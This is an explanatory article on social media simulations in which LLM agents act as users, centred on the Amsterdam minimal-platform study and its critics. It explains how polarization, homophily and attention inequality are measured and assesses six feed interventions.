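# Polarization in social simulations of language-model agents without competitive rewards

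## What these simulations are and how polarization is measured in them

A generative social simulation is a computer model of a group of people in which a large language model (LLM) decides what each member does. These simulations often imitate a social media platform. Each user is an LLM agent, a program that prompts a language model to choose actions and write messages as one person. Researchers let from fifty to several thousand of these users read, post and form ties, then examine the resulting network and opinions. In several simulations the users sort into partisan camps, although none of them is rewarded for beating the others. In other simulations they drift toward agreement. Both results provide a baseline for judging the claim that competition among AI agents causes extremism, because they show how similar agents behave without competitive rewards.

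These simulations are a form of agent-based modeling, in which a researcher specifies how individuals behave, simulates many of them together and observes what the group does. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) replace the usual fixed behavioral rules with language models. Their platform, built at the University of Amsterdam, is a convenient example of the process.

### How a simulation runs

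*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) divides a simulation into an environment, the agents, an engine that determines who acts when, and the measurements taken during and after the run. An agent starts as a persona, which is a description of a person for the language model to act as. Larooij and Törnberg draw their personas from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. The survey supplies age, income, education, religion, party and ideology, and a language model adds an occupation and hobbies.

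Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) use the same platform in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* and show what a persona looks like. It is a list of short sentences, such as "You are a strong Democrat." The persona includes a line that the agent loves any politician or organization the survey respondent rated 90 or above on a 100-point warmth scale, and a line that it hates any rated 10 or below. Each agent also has a public biography of at most 140 characters, which other agents see. The full persona appears only in the agent's own prompts.

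Some designs also give each agent a starting opinion on a numerical scale. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 100 agents a stance between −2 and 2 that never changes. *Agent-based Modeling* (Jiang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) scores real Reddit comments about gun control and abortion from −1 (strong opposition) to +1 (strong support). It assigns one score to each of 50 agents and has a language model write an opening statement to match.

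The agents also need a network. On the Amsterdam platform, it forms as agents choose to follow one another. Ye and colleagues fix it in advance. Jiang and colleagues rebuild it after every round, linking each agent to the five others whose current statements are closest to its original opinion. This rule builds some sorting into the model, which affects how the results should be interpreted.

At each step, the Amsterdam program picks a user at random and assembles a timeline of ten posts, five from accounts the user follows and five from accounts the user does not. In choosing the second five, the program favors posts that already have many reposts. A user who is considering a new post also gets ten headlines, drawn at random from a stock of 210,000 news items. The program puts the persona and this material into a prompt. According to Michailidis and colleagues, the agent can then repost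 one of the ten posts, share a headline with a comment, or do nothing. If the agent reposts, a second prompt gives the biography and follower count of the post's author, and the agent decides whether to follow that author.

The program carries out the answer by adding the post, raising the repost count or creating the new tie, and the next user's timeline comes from the updated platform. A run repeats this thousands of times. Opinions can change during a run in some designs but not in others. On the Amsterdam platform, each user's persona stays the same in every prompt. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, each LLM agent reads its neighbors' statements every round and writes out its reasoning, a new opinion and a memory note. A separate language model then converts the opinion text into a number.

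The wording of the personas can decide whether a simulated network divides by party, so a divided network is not, on its own, evidence about the platform. Michailidis and colleagues kept the platform the same and changed only the personas. With the full personas, almost no ties crossed party lines. When they removed the love-and-hate lines and the line naming the agent's party, cross-party ties rose toward the 21.5% that another team had measured among US legislators on Twitter. The agents still had an ideology (such as "slightly liberal") and a list of political concerns.

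### The older models

Models of this kind, in which no agent gains from another's loss, produced division long before language models existed. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, agents of two groups occupy squares on a grid, and an agent moves when too few of its neighbors belong to its own group. Even a mild preference for one's own group can lead to a highly segregated grid. In the simplest models of opinion, every agent repeatedly adopts the average of its neighbors' opinions, and under mild conditions everyone ends up agreeing. In bounded-confidence models, agents average only with others whose opinions are within a set distance of their own, so the population can break into clusters that no longer influence each other. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each agent keeps a private opinion s and expresses (m + ρs)/(1 + ρ), where m is the average opinion of its neighbors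 and ρ is its stubbornness. An agent with a private opinion of 0.7, a stubbornness of 0.5 and neighbors who average 0.1 will express 0.3. Disagreement persists because the private opinions still affect what agents express, but it cannot grow beyond the range of opinions that the agents started with, since every new value is an average of existing ones.

The newer simulations add language, which makes them less transparent. A modeler can read Schelling's rule and vary the threshold. An LLM agent may instead receive an instruction such as "You strongly prefer to connect with like-minded others" (from Michailidis and colleagues), and how much that sentence counts against the rest of the persona depends on the language model. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a review by Larooij and Törnberg, argues that such black-box agents may worsen the old difficulty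 of checking simulations against reality.

### What "without competitive rewards" means

A competitive reward is a payoff or training signal that an agent gets by winning votes, sales or attention away from rivals. A simulation has no competitive rewards if nobody trains, scores or rewards its agents for outdoing one another.

Ye and colleagues ran one simulation with payoffs and one without. In their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose ten times whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. The game is only partly competitive, since both players do well by cooperating, but one can profit at the other's expense. Their social media simulation has no points. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), an earlier paper by the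 same researchers, describes the simulation's patterns as coming "from local interaction rather than explicit optimization."

The boundary is less clear for attention. On the Amsterdam platform, widely reposted posts reach more timelines, so posts in effect compete for visibility. But the agents that write them earn no points, and the language model is not adjusted toward whatever spread best. The platform therefore counts as free of competitive rewards, though not of popularity effects. Jiang and colleagues call their simulation a game, but no agent in it gains by defeating another. The rule-based agents minimize a cost function that rises with distance from their neighbors and from their own original opinion, and the LLM agents have no cost function.

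Even without competitive rewards, all of these simulations retain some influence from competition, because the language models learned from text that people wrote while competing for votes and attention. The no-competition baseline is therefore the behavior of off-the-shelf LLM agents with no competitive reward added.

### Three outcomes under one name

Researchers in this field use the word "polarization" for several outcomes that need not occur together.

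Opinion polarization is the movement of agents' stated views away from the middle into opposed camps. Jiang and colleagues measure it by the variance of opinions, which is the average squared distance from the mean. On their scale, the variance is 0 if all agents agree and 1 if half are at −1 and half at +1. Variance measures how spread out opinions are, but only loosely whether they form camps. Two tight camps at −0.5 and +0.5 have a variance of 0.25, which is lower than the 0.33 for opinions scattered evenly over the whole scale.

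Political homophily is the tendency of agents to form ties with others on the same political side. When it is strong, the network contains echo chambers, which are parts of the network where agents mostly see views like their own.

Partisan amplification means that more partisan users get more followers or reposts. Larooij and Törnberg call this the "social media prism," after a book by Chris Bail, because the amplification makes politics look more extreme than it is. To measure how partisan a user is, Michailidis and colleagues take the absolute difference between the survey respondent's warmth ratings for Republicans and Democrats and divide it by 100. Someone who rates one party 85 and the other 15 scores 0.7.

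In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, two measures of polarization gave very different results. In populations of only LLM agents, the variance of opinions settled at 0.30, about half the 0.60 of populations that followed the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, so the LLM agents were less polarized by that measure. But their networks split into communities far more sharply than randomly rewired networks in which every agent kept its number of ties, by 18 standard deviations on abortion and 23 on gun control. Jiang and colleagues attribute these echo chambers to the rule that links similar agents.

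In the social media simulation by Ye and colleagues, agents' stances are fixed, so opinions cannot polarize. The underlying network is also fixed, but agents can still sort themselves through whom they repost and reply to. Larooij and Törnberg examine the follower network and the distribution of attention, so their results concern homophily and amplification and do not show whether any agent's views would have changed.

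### The E–I index and the size of the groups

The usual measure of homophily in these studies is the E–I index, for external and internal ties. *Are we always in strife?* (2022), a study of echo chambers among Australian Twitter users, traces it to a 1988 paper by David Krackhardt and Robert Stern. With E as the number of ties between groups and I as the number of ties within them:

E–I index = (E − I) / (E + I)

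In a network with eight ties between users of the same party and two across parties, the index is (2 − 8)/10 = −0.6. It would be −1 if all ten ties were within parties, and 0 if five were within parties and five across.

Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025), in *Homophily in Complex Networks*, warn against reading an index of 0 as "no preference" and anything below it as homophily, because the formula has no term for group size. Suppose a share f of users belongs to one party and the rest to the other, and everyone follows at random. Both ends of a tie are in the first party with probability f² and in the second with probability (1 − f)². *Explaining intersectional segregation in multi-attribute social networks* (2026) gives the sum of the two as the expected within-group share when everyone has the same number of ties. The remaining 2f(1 − f) of ties cross between parties, and subtracting the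 within-group share from this gives an expected index of 4f(1 − f) − 1.

| Party split | Cross-party ties expected among ten | E–I index under random following |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 60 / 40 | 4.8 | −0.04 |
| 70 / 30 | 4.2 | −0.16 |
| 80 / 20 | 3.2 | −0.36 |
| 90 / 10 | 1.8 | −0.64 |

The example network at −0.6 is strongly sorted if the population is evenly divided, but if the population is split 90 to 10, we would expect the same value even from users who ignore party.

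The Amsterdam platform averaged −0.84, meaning that 92% of ties stayed within a party. Random following would produce that figure only if the parties were split about 96 to 4. American partisans are divided far more evenly, so group size cannot explain the result. Group size could matter a good deal for values closer to zero, or for comparisons between simulations with different populations.

Other measures include this correction. For example, *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) uses Coleman's index, which is 0 under random mixing whatever the group sizes, and reports homophily and group-size imbalance separately. The index takes the within-group share above the chance level and divides it by the largest excess possible. Applied to the ten-tie network as a whole, this gives (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6 if the parties are equal in size, and (0.8 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38,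 if they are split 80 to 20.

### Measuring attention

For inequality of attention the standard measure is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all users have the same number of followers, toward 1, when one user has them all. It adds up the differences between all pairs of users and scales the total:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of followers of user i, n is the number of users and x̄ is the average number of followers. Five users with 0, 0, 1, 1 and 8 followers have an average of 2. Counting each pair twice, the differences between their follower counts add up to 68, so G = 68/(2 × 25 × 2) = 0.68.

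Like the E–I index, the Gini coefficient has a chance level that is easy to overlook. If a large number of posts receive one repost each on average, and the reposts are distributed at random, many posts get none, a few get three or four, and the coefficient is about 0.52. The coefficient also doesn't measure political views. G would be 0.68 whether the user with eight followers was a strong partisan or a moderate.

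Larooij and Törnberg measure partisan amplification separately, using the correlation r between how partisan users are and how many followers or reposts they get. They report averages of 0.11 for followers and 0.09 for reposts. The square of r gives the share of the variation in attention that goes along with partisanship. If both quantities are expressed in standard deviations from their averages, the best straight-line prediction of a user's followers is r times the user's partisanship. Because variance is an average of squares, the predictions have a variance of r² out of a total of 1, and the other 1 − r² is scatter around the line. A correlation of 0.11 thus accounts for about 1.2% of the variance in followers, and one of 0.09 for about 0.8% of the variance in reposts. Larooij and Törnberg call the correlations relatively weak. A platform change that doubled r from 0.1 to 0.2 would quadruple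 the share from 1% to 4%, but other factors would still account for 96% of the variance.

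## The Amsterdam simulation of a minimal platform

Larooij and Törnberg built their platform to see which of social media's familiar problems would appear on a site with almost no features. Its users can only post, repost and follow one another. In the baseline simulation, 500 agents with personas from the American National Election Studies interact for 10,000 steps. GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model, makes their decisions. Each step is one agent's turn, so an agent gets about 20 turns in a run. It can follow at most one new account per turn, so by the end the average agent follows at most 20 of the 499 others.

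### One agent's turn

The order of events within a turn matters. Suppose that midway through a run, the program picks the agent whose persona Michailidis and colleagues print in their paper. She is a 32-year-old data analyst from California with a graduate degree and a high income. She is a strong Democrat who voted for Joe Biden in 2020 and considers herself slightly liberal. She loves Democrats, Biden, scientists and journalists, and she hates Donald Trump, the National Rifle Association and Christian fundamentalists. She thinks health care is among the most important problems, and she likes wine tasting, art galleries and podcasts.

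The program first fills the agent's timeline. Half the posts come from accounts the agent follows, and these can include strangers' posts that those accounts have reposted. The other half are posts by strangers, chosen at random with more weight given to those with more reposts. The program ignores the agent's party and history when choosing them, so a Democrat and a Republican who don't follow an author have the same chance of seeing that author's post in this half.

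An agent might see one popular post attacking a Republican health-care plan, another defending gun owners, and ten random headlines, including one about a wine festival. If the language model picks that headline, it writes a comment, the program publishes the two together as a new post with no reposts, and the turn ends without the agent following anyone new. If the model picks the health-care post instead, the program adds one to that post's repost count. The post is then more likely to reach other agents who don't follow its author, and it can also appear in the timelines of the agent's own followers. The program gives the agent the option to follow the author only after a repost. If the agent does, the author's posts and reposts can appear in the first half of its timeline from then on.

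During a run, an agent can follow the author of a post only by reposting that post. It can't search for accounts or follow an author whose posts it has only read.

### The results of five runs

Larooij and Törnberg ran the base model five times.

| Measure | Average of five runs | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| E–I index | −0.84 (range −0.74 to −0.89) | 92% of ties stay within a party (range 87% to 94.5%) |
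| Gini coefficient, followers | 0.83 | As unequal as if 17% of users shared all the followers |
| Gini coefficient, reposts | 0.94 | As unequal as if 6% of posts shared all the reposts |
| Correlation of partisanship with followers | 0.11 | About 1.2% of the variance |
| Correlation of partisanship with reposts | 0.09 | About 0.8% of the variance |

The translations of the Gini coefficients assume a simple case in which a fraction q of users share all the followers equally and everyone else has none. The coefficient is then 1 − q, so 0.83 corresponds to 85 of the 500 users having all the followers. Larooij and Törnberg liken the distribution in their runs to a power law, in which a few accounts have very many followers and the rest have progressively fewer. If users gained followers at random, a coefficient of 0.83 would occur only in a nearly empty network, with an average of about one follower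 for every five users.

The party sorting is strong in every run. Larooij and Törnberg write that it mirrors the homophily of real platforms. It does go in the same direction, but it is probably stronger. Among the US legislators on Twitter whom Michailidis and colleagues use as a benchmark, 21.5% of ties cross party lines, which gives an E–I index of −0.57. All five simulated networks are much more divided than that, though we would expect a sample of ordinary voters to be less sorted than legislators, who are professional partisans. The benchmark is rough, since the legislators' data come from the pandemic year of 2020 and elected officials have their own reasons for following each other.

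The evidence for partisan amplification is much weaker, and in one of the five runs the more partisan users had almost no advantage. Sampling noise could explain that run. With 500 users, a true correlation of 0.11 would typically produce a measured value between about 0.02 and 0.20. The real range is wider because a few accounts hold most of the followers, so the correlation can change substantially depending on whether the three or four most popular accounts belong to strong partisans or to moderates. Michailidis and colleagues also saw the correlation with reposts vary widely between runs, in an experiment where they altered the agents' public biographies.

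The partisanship score and the love and hate lines in the persona come from the same warmth ratings. A respondent who rated Democrats 95 and Republicans 5 gets a score of 0.9, and the matching agent's prompt also tells it to love Democrats and hate Republicans. A positive correlation may therefore arise partly because language models tend to pick posts that other language models wrote under such instructions.

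### How reposts build the follower network

Larooij and Törnberg explain all three results with one feedback loop. Agents repost what provokes a reaction, reposts determine which authors other agents see, agents follow some of those authors, and the accounts they follow supply half of their next timeline. They write that reposting "incrementally constructs the follower network." *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot* (Tangermann, 2025) quotes a similar remark Törnberg made to the technology site Ars Technica, that toxic content "also shapes the network structures that are formed," and that those structures then determine what people see.

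The loop is plausible, and a rough calculation gives a sense of how much it might contribute. In the average run, ties within a party outnumber ties across parties by 92 to 8, or 11.5 to 1. A new tie takes two decisions, a repost and a follow. Suppose that half of the posts an agent sees come from each party, and that at each decision the agent is b times as likely to say yes to its own side. The ratio of within-party to cross-party ties is then:

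ratio = b × b = b²

To reach 11.5, b has to be about 3.4.

Now add the loop. If 92% of the posts from followed accounts come from the agent's own party and the posts from strangers are evenly mixed, about 7.1 of the ten posts on the timeline come from the agent's own side and 2.9 from the other. That is a head start of 2.4 to 1 before the agent has decided anything:

ratio = 2.4 × b²

Here b only has to be about 2.2. With the same b and no loop, about 83% of ties would stay within a party (an E–I index of −0.66), so the loop raises that share to 92% in this example. The loop's true contribution is probably smaller, because the calculation treats every post as a chance for a new tie, even though some posts come from accounts the agent already follows.

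The loop also requires agents to have a partisan preference. If b is 1, agents ignore party. An agent that happens to follow 60% co-partisans will then see only 55% co-partisan posts, because the half of its timeline that comes from strangers is evenly mixed. The imbalance shrinks with each round, and the network drifts back to an even mix.

The five runs therefore cannot show how important the loop is, because it operated in all of them, and strong preferences without a loop would produce the same E–I index as milder preferences with one. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, the published version of Larooij and Törnberg's own review of the field, criticizes this kind of gap. It faults studies for relying on outcome measures that are only loosely tied to the mechanisms behind them.

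### A comparison with communities that people leave

A simpler model from the same month, which uses no language models, helps to separate the effect of a platform's structure from the effect of its users' preferences. *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (Törnberg, 2025) adapts Schelling's segregation model to online communities such as forums and group chats. Its 100 agents, each with one of two fixed opinions, start out scattered across 20 communities. At each step, one agent meets ten members of its community and moves to another community at random if the share who agree with it is at or below a threshold.

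The agents in this model tolerate a great deal of disagreement, yet the communities separate almost completely once the threshold passes about 10%. Below 10%, an agent in an evenly mixed community leaves only if none of the ten members it meets shares its opinion, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Just above 10%, it also leaves if exactly one does, which can happen in ten ways, so the probability rises to 11 in 1,024. Each departure leaves the remaining members who hold that opinion more outnumbered and therefore more likely to leave.

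Here the structure produces more division than anyone wants. But Törnberg argues that networks of followers like Twitter's "are unlikely to produce more homogeneity than users desire." Unfollowing someone changes one's own feed without making anyone else less satisfied with theirs, so there is no cascade. *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* (Törnberg, 2026), the journal version of the work, adds that models of networks usually reach segregation through agents who keep choosing similar contacts, which he calls an "intent-driven" view of segregation.

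The Amsterdam platform is a network of followers. If Törnberg's argument is right, the platform's extreme sorting mostly reflects how strongly the agents prefer their own party. That fits poorly with the conclusion he and Larooij drew from the simulation, that the problems may lie in the architecture of social media. The loop could still add to the sorting, as it does in the calculation above, but the architecture would be amplifying a preference the agents had from the start.

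### Where the preference comes from

Michailidis and colleagues measured the preference directly by giving each persona a questionnaire before the simulation. They put each question in a separate prompt, so no agent had contact with another. Two of the questions were whether the agent would follow a member of its own party and whether it would follow a member of the opposing party. The gap between the two answers was widest with the full personas, and it was the same for Democrats and Republicans. The agents also reported a difference in warmth toward the two parties that was 15 points larger, on a 100-point scale, than that of the survey respondents they were meant to represent. Most of what the E–I index later measures was therefore present before the agents had posted anything.

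An experiment by the same researchers suggests that much of the sorting happens when an agent picks a post to repost, before it decides whether to follow the author. When they removed the partisan statements only from the public biographies, which an agent sees when deciding whether to follow an author, the network stayed about as divided as before. It became much more mixed only when they removed the statements from the private personas too. This evidence is indirect, because a biography without a party label can still reveal a person's politics.

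The personas are fixed, so the preference never changes during a run, whatever its source. A network can split almost in two while every agent keeps the politics it started with. An increase in partisan amplification would mean only that attention had shifted toward the agents who were already the most partisan.

### The claim that no recommendation algorithm is needed

Larooij and Törnberg draw a strong conclusion from the base model. They write that homophily, unequal attention and the amplification of extreme voices can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization." They present this as a challenge to the common view that algorithmic curation is the main cause of social media's problems. Other writers have picked up the claim. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes the platform as a network "without recommendation engines" that produced echo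 chambers in conflict with each other, and lists echo chambers as a risk of interacting AI systems in general. (The measures in the table cover follows and reposts. None of them measures conflict between the camps.)

The description doesn't fit the timeline very well, because most people would call the repost-weighted half a crude recommendation algorithm. The platform does lack personalization, since the draw depends on nothing about the reader except whom they follow, and it has no system that learns how to keep users engaged. The narrower claim that these patterns can arise without personalized or engagement-maximizing feeds would be accurate.

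Agents with full personas seem to sort themselves by party under almost any feed, so the sorting probably doesn't depend on the repost-weighted half of the timeline. That half ignores party, so it can't directly steer Democrats toward Democrats. Michailidis and colleagues also found nearly complete segregation when the program filled five of the feed's ten places with posts chosen to favor the opposing party. They report consistent results with a feed of the ten most recent posts, where repost counts play no role.

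Unequal attention is different, because favoring posts that already have reposts is a well-known way to create it. Suppose a post's odds of selection were proportional to its repost count. A post with 20 reposts would then reach ten times as many strangers as a post with two. If readers liked both equally, it would also gain new reposts ten times as fast, so a lead that began with luck would last. Some inequality would surely remain without the weighting, since followers also pass posts along. But the ranking rule must account for part of the 0.94, and Tangermann reports that attention became less unequal when Larooij and Törnberg switched to a chronological feed, one of the six changes they tested.

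The weighting may account for part of the partisan amplification. It has no built-in preference for partisans, but if agents are slightly more inclined to repost them, it will show their posts to more strangers and enlarge their advantage. The base runs don't show how much of the already small correlation would remain without the weighting.

### Replications and publication

Larooij and Törnberg repeated the simulation with Meta's Llama and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and report broadly similar patterns. The results are therefore not specific to GPT-4o-mini. Michailidis and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with three newer models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They ran each setting ten times for 5,000 steps, but cut the simulation to 200 agents and 2,000 steps for GPT-5.4-mini because of the cost. The effect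 of the personas was consistent across all four models.

The original paper appeared as a preprint in August 2025, and Michailidis and colleagues, including Törnberg, still cited it as a preprint in October 2026. Their study is the most direct criticism of the original paper so far. Larooij and Törnberg had already described their findings as a starting point for further inquiry and warned that language models bring hidden biases into a simulation. They also noted that a single run took several hours, which limited how many variations they could try.

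They did not vary the personas in the base model, and agreement between language models does not make up for that. Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini all received personas built from the same survey by the same rules, including the lines about whom to love and whom to hate. Models that follow instructions well should respond to those lines in much the same way, so they would produce similar networks even if the real survey respondents would have behaved quite differently.

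## Six platform changes tested in the Amsterdam simulation

Larooij and Törnberg then tested whether changes to the platform would reduce the party sorting, inequality and partisan amplification seen in the base model. They ran each of six proposals from the research literature five times and compared the averages with those of the five base runs.

Four of the six changes each replace the repost-weighted rule for choosing the five timeline posts from accounts an agent doesn't follow. The half of the timeline from followed accounts stays the same. The other two changes remove information from the agents' prompts.

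| Condition | Party sorting (E–I index) | Partisan amplification | Gini, followers / reposts | Largest following | Average followers | Most reposts of one post | Follow prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.84 | 0.11 / 0.09 | 0.83 / 0.94 | 203 | 6.9 | 243 | 73.6% |
| Chronological feed | not reduced | stronger | 0.51 / 0.73 | 56 | 6.9 | 57 | 69.5% |
| Downplay dominant posts | no measurable effect | no measurable effect | lower | 132 | 7.4 | 121 | 74.2% |
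| Boost the other party | little effect | little effect | little effect | 188 | 6.9 | 181 | 77.1% |
| Bridging attributes | −0.74 | much weaker | slightly higher | 168 | 5.9 | 180 | 64.3% |
| Hide counts | largely unchanged | largely unchanged | largely unchanged | 190 | 8.4 | 169 | 81.5% |
| Hide biographies | largely unchanged | largely unchanged | slightly higher | 192 | 6.1 | 200 | 68.5% |

The base model's amplification figures are correlations of partisanship with followers and with reposts. Where the table has words instead of numbers, the wording follows Larooij and Törnberg's descriptions.

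### Changes aimed at popularity

The chronological feed shows the newest posts by strangers instead of the most reposted ones. Its advocates expect it to spread attention more evenly and to show people less polarizing material. Larooij and Törnberg cite Bandy and Diakopoulos, who found that Twitter's chronological feed carried less low-quality news than its algorithmic feed.

The chronological feed had by far the largest effect on inequality. In the base model, 41% of the other users followed the most popular account, compared with only 11% with the chronological feed. The Gini coefficients fell to 0.51 for followers and 0.73 for reposts. With these averages, chance alone would produce coefficients of about 0.21 for followers and 0.50 for reposts. The chronological feed therefore removed roughly half of the inequality beyond chance in both cases.

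Larooij and Törnberg's explanation is that the change breaks the feedback between a post's popularity and its visibility. This follows almost directly from the rule. Agents write a new post on about 46% of turns, so a post stays among the five newest for about 11 turns (5/0.46), however many reposts it has, and every post reaches a similar, small number of strangers. Popular posts evidently still spread through the half of the timeline that comes from followed accounts. The most reposted post averaged 57 reposts, far more than 11 strangers could supply, assuming that a repost doesn't move a post back to the top of the feed.

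Party sorting didn't fall, which is unsurprising because the program doesn't use party under either the old rule or the new one. Partisan amplification grew without the repost weighting, so the weighting can't be its main source.

Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more against a neutral backdrop. Another possibility is that the chronological feed raised the correlation between partisanship and followers by narrowing the spread of follower counts. The correlation equals the number of extra followers associated with one standard deviation of partisanship, divided by the standard deviation of follower counts. Suppose the extra followers number 2 under both feeds. If follower counts have a standard deviation of 20 in the base model, the correlation is 2/20 = 0.1. If the chronological feed reduces that standard deviation to 8, the correlation rises to 2/8 = 0.25, even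 though partisans' advantage in followers is unchanged. The 20 and the 8 are guesses, but the spread must have shrunk a good deal, since the average stayed at 6.9 followers while the largest following fell from 203 to 56.

Downplaying dominant posts reverses the weighting, so the program favors strangers' posts with few reposts. The proposal responds to the concern that ranking by engagement spreads sensational and divisive material. It reduced inequality less than chronological order did, even though it works directly against popularity. A likely reason is that the vast majority of posts have no reposts. The rule weights these posts equally, so agents see a random selection of them, whereas chronological order gives every post a turn.

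Hiding the follower and repost counts removes them from the prompts but leaves the ranking in place. Earlier research had linked such counts to unequal attention, outrage and the spread of misinformation. Without them, reposts rose from 52.5% to 58.6% of all actions, and agents accepted more of the prompts to follow an author. Larooij and Törnberg infer that agents use the counts to judge an author's standing, noting that agents often mentioned follower counts when explaining their choices. Those explanations are weaker evidence than the change in behavior, because a language model's explanation of a choice need not match what produced it.

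Hiding the numbers barely changed inequality. Together with the chronological result, this suggests that attention in the simulation becomes unequal largely because the program ranks posts by reposts, and much less because agents can see what is popular.

### Changes aimed at party lines

Viewpoint diversification boosts posts from the other party. The further a stranger is from the reader politically, the more likely their posts are to appear. Advocates hope that people who see more of the other side will become less segregated, but the change had little effect on any outcome in the simulation.

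That result is informative, because a simple model of the agents predicts a large effect. Suppose that agents repost and follow in proportion to what they see, with a constant preference for their own side. Let s be the share of ties within a party, and take the extreme case in which all five strangers' posts come from the other party. The timeline then holds 5s posts from the agent's own party and 10 − 5s from the other, and the network settles where:

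s / (1 − s) = k × 5s / (10 − 5s)

Here k is the agent's combined preference for its own side when reposting and following. For the base model, where 92% of ties stay within a party, k is about 4.7 if strangers' posts are evenly mixed. The equation then gives s = 0.73, or an E–I index of −0.46.

The simulated network barely changed. The actual boost may have been weaker than in this extreme case, but the model is probably also wrong about how agents choose. An agent can repost only one of the ten posts in its timeline, so if the half from accounts it follows includes a few posts from its own side, it can choose one of those and ignore the rest. Larooij and Törnberg likewise report that agents kept engaging mainly with like-minded content, and they compare this with research in which exposing people to opposing views was not enough to bring them together.

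Hiding biographies removes the author's short self-description from the prompt in which an agent decides whether to follow. This is meant to reduce how much people sort themselves by identity. Agents chose to follow slightly less often, but the network stayed about as divided. The same happened to the division when Michailidis and colleagues deleted only the partisan parts of biographies.

Ranking by bridging attributes uses Perspective API, a Google tool that scores text, to favor strangers' posts with high scores for qualities related to empathy and reasoning. These posts are meant to encourage understanding more than provocative posts do. *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper by Törnberg, Chris Bail and two colleagues, tested a different kind of bridging. Its simulated feed highlighted posts that users with opposing political views had liked, and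 conversation across party lines became more constructive and less toxic. The newer simulation scores only the wording, so a courteous, well-argued partisan post can rank highly even if nobody on the other side likes it. The two simulations also measured different things, so the newer one's modest results don't contradict the earlier finding.

Bridging was the only change that substantially weakened partisan amplification, and it reduced party sorting more than any other. The share of ties crossing party lines rose from 8% to 13%, partly because agents accepted fewer follows. If the index covers all ties, the average user gained about 0.2 cross-party followers and lost about 1.2 from the same party.

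Inequality rose slightly under bridging. Larooij and Törnberg attribute this to a narrow set of high-scoring posts taking most of the visibility, and they describe a trade-off between the quality of content and the range of voices. Their explanation is plausible because a post has the same score for every reader. But hiding biographies also raised inequality slightly, and it doesn't affect the ranking. The two conditions had the fewest ties per user, and a Gini coefficient tends to rise when users have fewer followers on average, so some of the increase under bridging may come from the lower number of ties. The largest following and the highest repost count both fell under bridging, so the most popular accounts and posts did not become more dominant.

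### How much five runs can show

With five runs per condition, only large effects stand out clearly from chance variation. The effect of chronological order on inequality is large enough, since the follower Gini coefficient averaged 0.51 under chronological order, far below the range of 0.82 to 0.84 across the base runs.

The effect of bridging on party sorting is less certain. The five base runs, which had no intervention, had E–I indices of −0.74, −0.86, −0.85, −0.89 and −0.84, and the first of these matches the bridging average. Their standard deviation is 0.057, so the standard error of their average is 0.025. If the bridging runs varied as much, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 0.036. The observed difference of 0.10 is a little under three times that, and a t-test would give a p-value of roughly 0.03.

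Larooij and Törnberg compared six changes on five measures, making 30 comparisons. Even if no change had any effect, we would expect one or two comparisons to have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. The bridging result would be reasonable evidence that bridging reduces sorting if it were the only comparison, but it is weaker evidence as one of 30.

Partisan amplification was also weaker under bridging, but this may add little evidence that the change works beyond the improvement in party sorting. The base run that scored −0.74 also had the weakest amplification, with correlations of only 0.01 for followers and 0.03 for reposts. Party sorting and amplification may therefore rise and fall together by chance, for example if a run draws fewer strong partisans from the survey.

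### Whether the architecture is at fault

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may lie in the architecture of social media, which they describe as "networks that grow through emotionally reactive sharing." Part of their argument is that a platform with very few features had the problems and six changes failed to remove them, so the cause may be something more basic that all the versions share.

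All the versions shared an architecture, but their agents also had personas built by the same rules, chose from ten posts at a time and could follow an author only after reposting. The six tests can't show which of these features produces the sorting.

When Michailidis and colleagues changed the personas and kept the feed the same, party sorting changed more than it did under any of the six platform changes. In a checklist for future studies, they write that a claim about architecture needs "the architecture varied and the personas held fixed." Their experiment did the reverse, so it shows that personas matter a great deal but can't rule out that a different architecture would also help.

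The argument from elimination has some force for party sorting but is weak for inequality. In every condition, at least 87% of ties on average stayed within a party, whereas changing one ranking rule removed about half of the inequality beyond what chance would produce. The Donut (2025), a news digest, overlooks this difference when it attributes the bad outcomes in general to networks in which well-connected users attract still more connections. Chronological order weakened that process, but party sorting remained.

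A direct test would change how ties form, for instance by letting agents follow authors after only reading their posts. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) comes closer to such a test, although it studies information quality, not polarization. It combines each of four architectures, modeled on Reddit, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok, with a chronological feed and a popularity-based one. It runs each of the eight combinations ten times, using the same process to generate the agents.

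A different platform architecture is not necessarily better. According to *Social media platform interventions fail to address core structural problems*, a story on the marketing news site PPC Land, the Amsterdam research points toward spatial or group-based platforms with more local interactions. But groups can divide too, as they do in Törnberg's model of online communities. In the journal version, Törnberg adds an example from the Reddit forum r/MensRights, where users whose language was further from the community's were more likely to leave.

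### Whether the effects are upper bounds

Larooij and Törnberg implemented each change in a more extreme form than a commercial platform plausibly could, so they treat the effects as upper bounds on what would happen in reality. This is reasonable, because a company would have to balance a bridging score against other goals, and some of its users might leave if the feed became dull, which the simulated users can't do.

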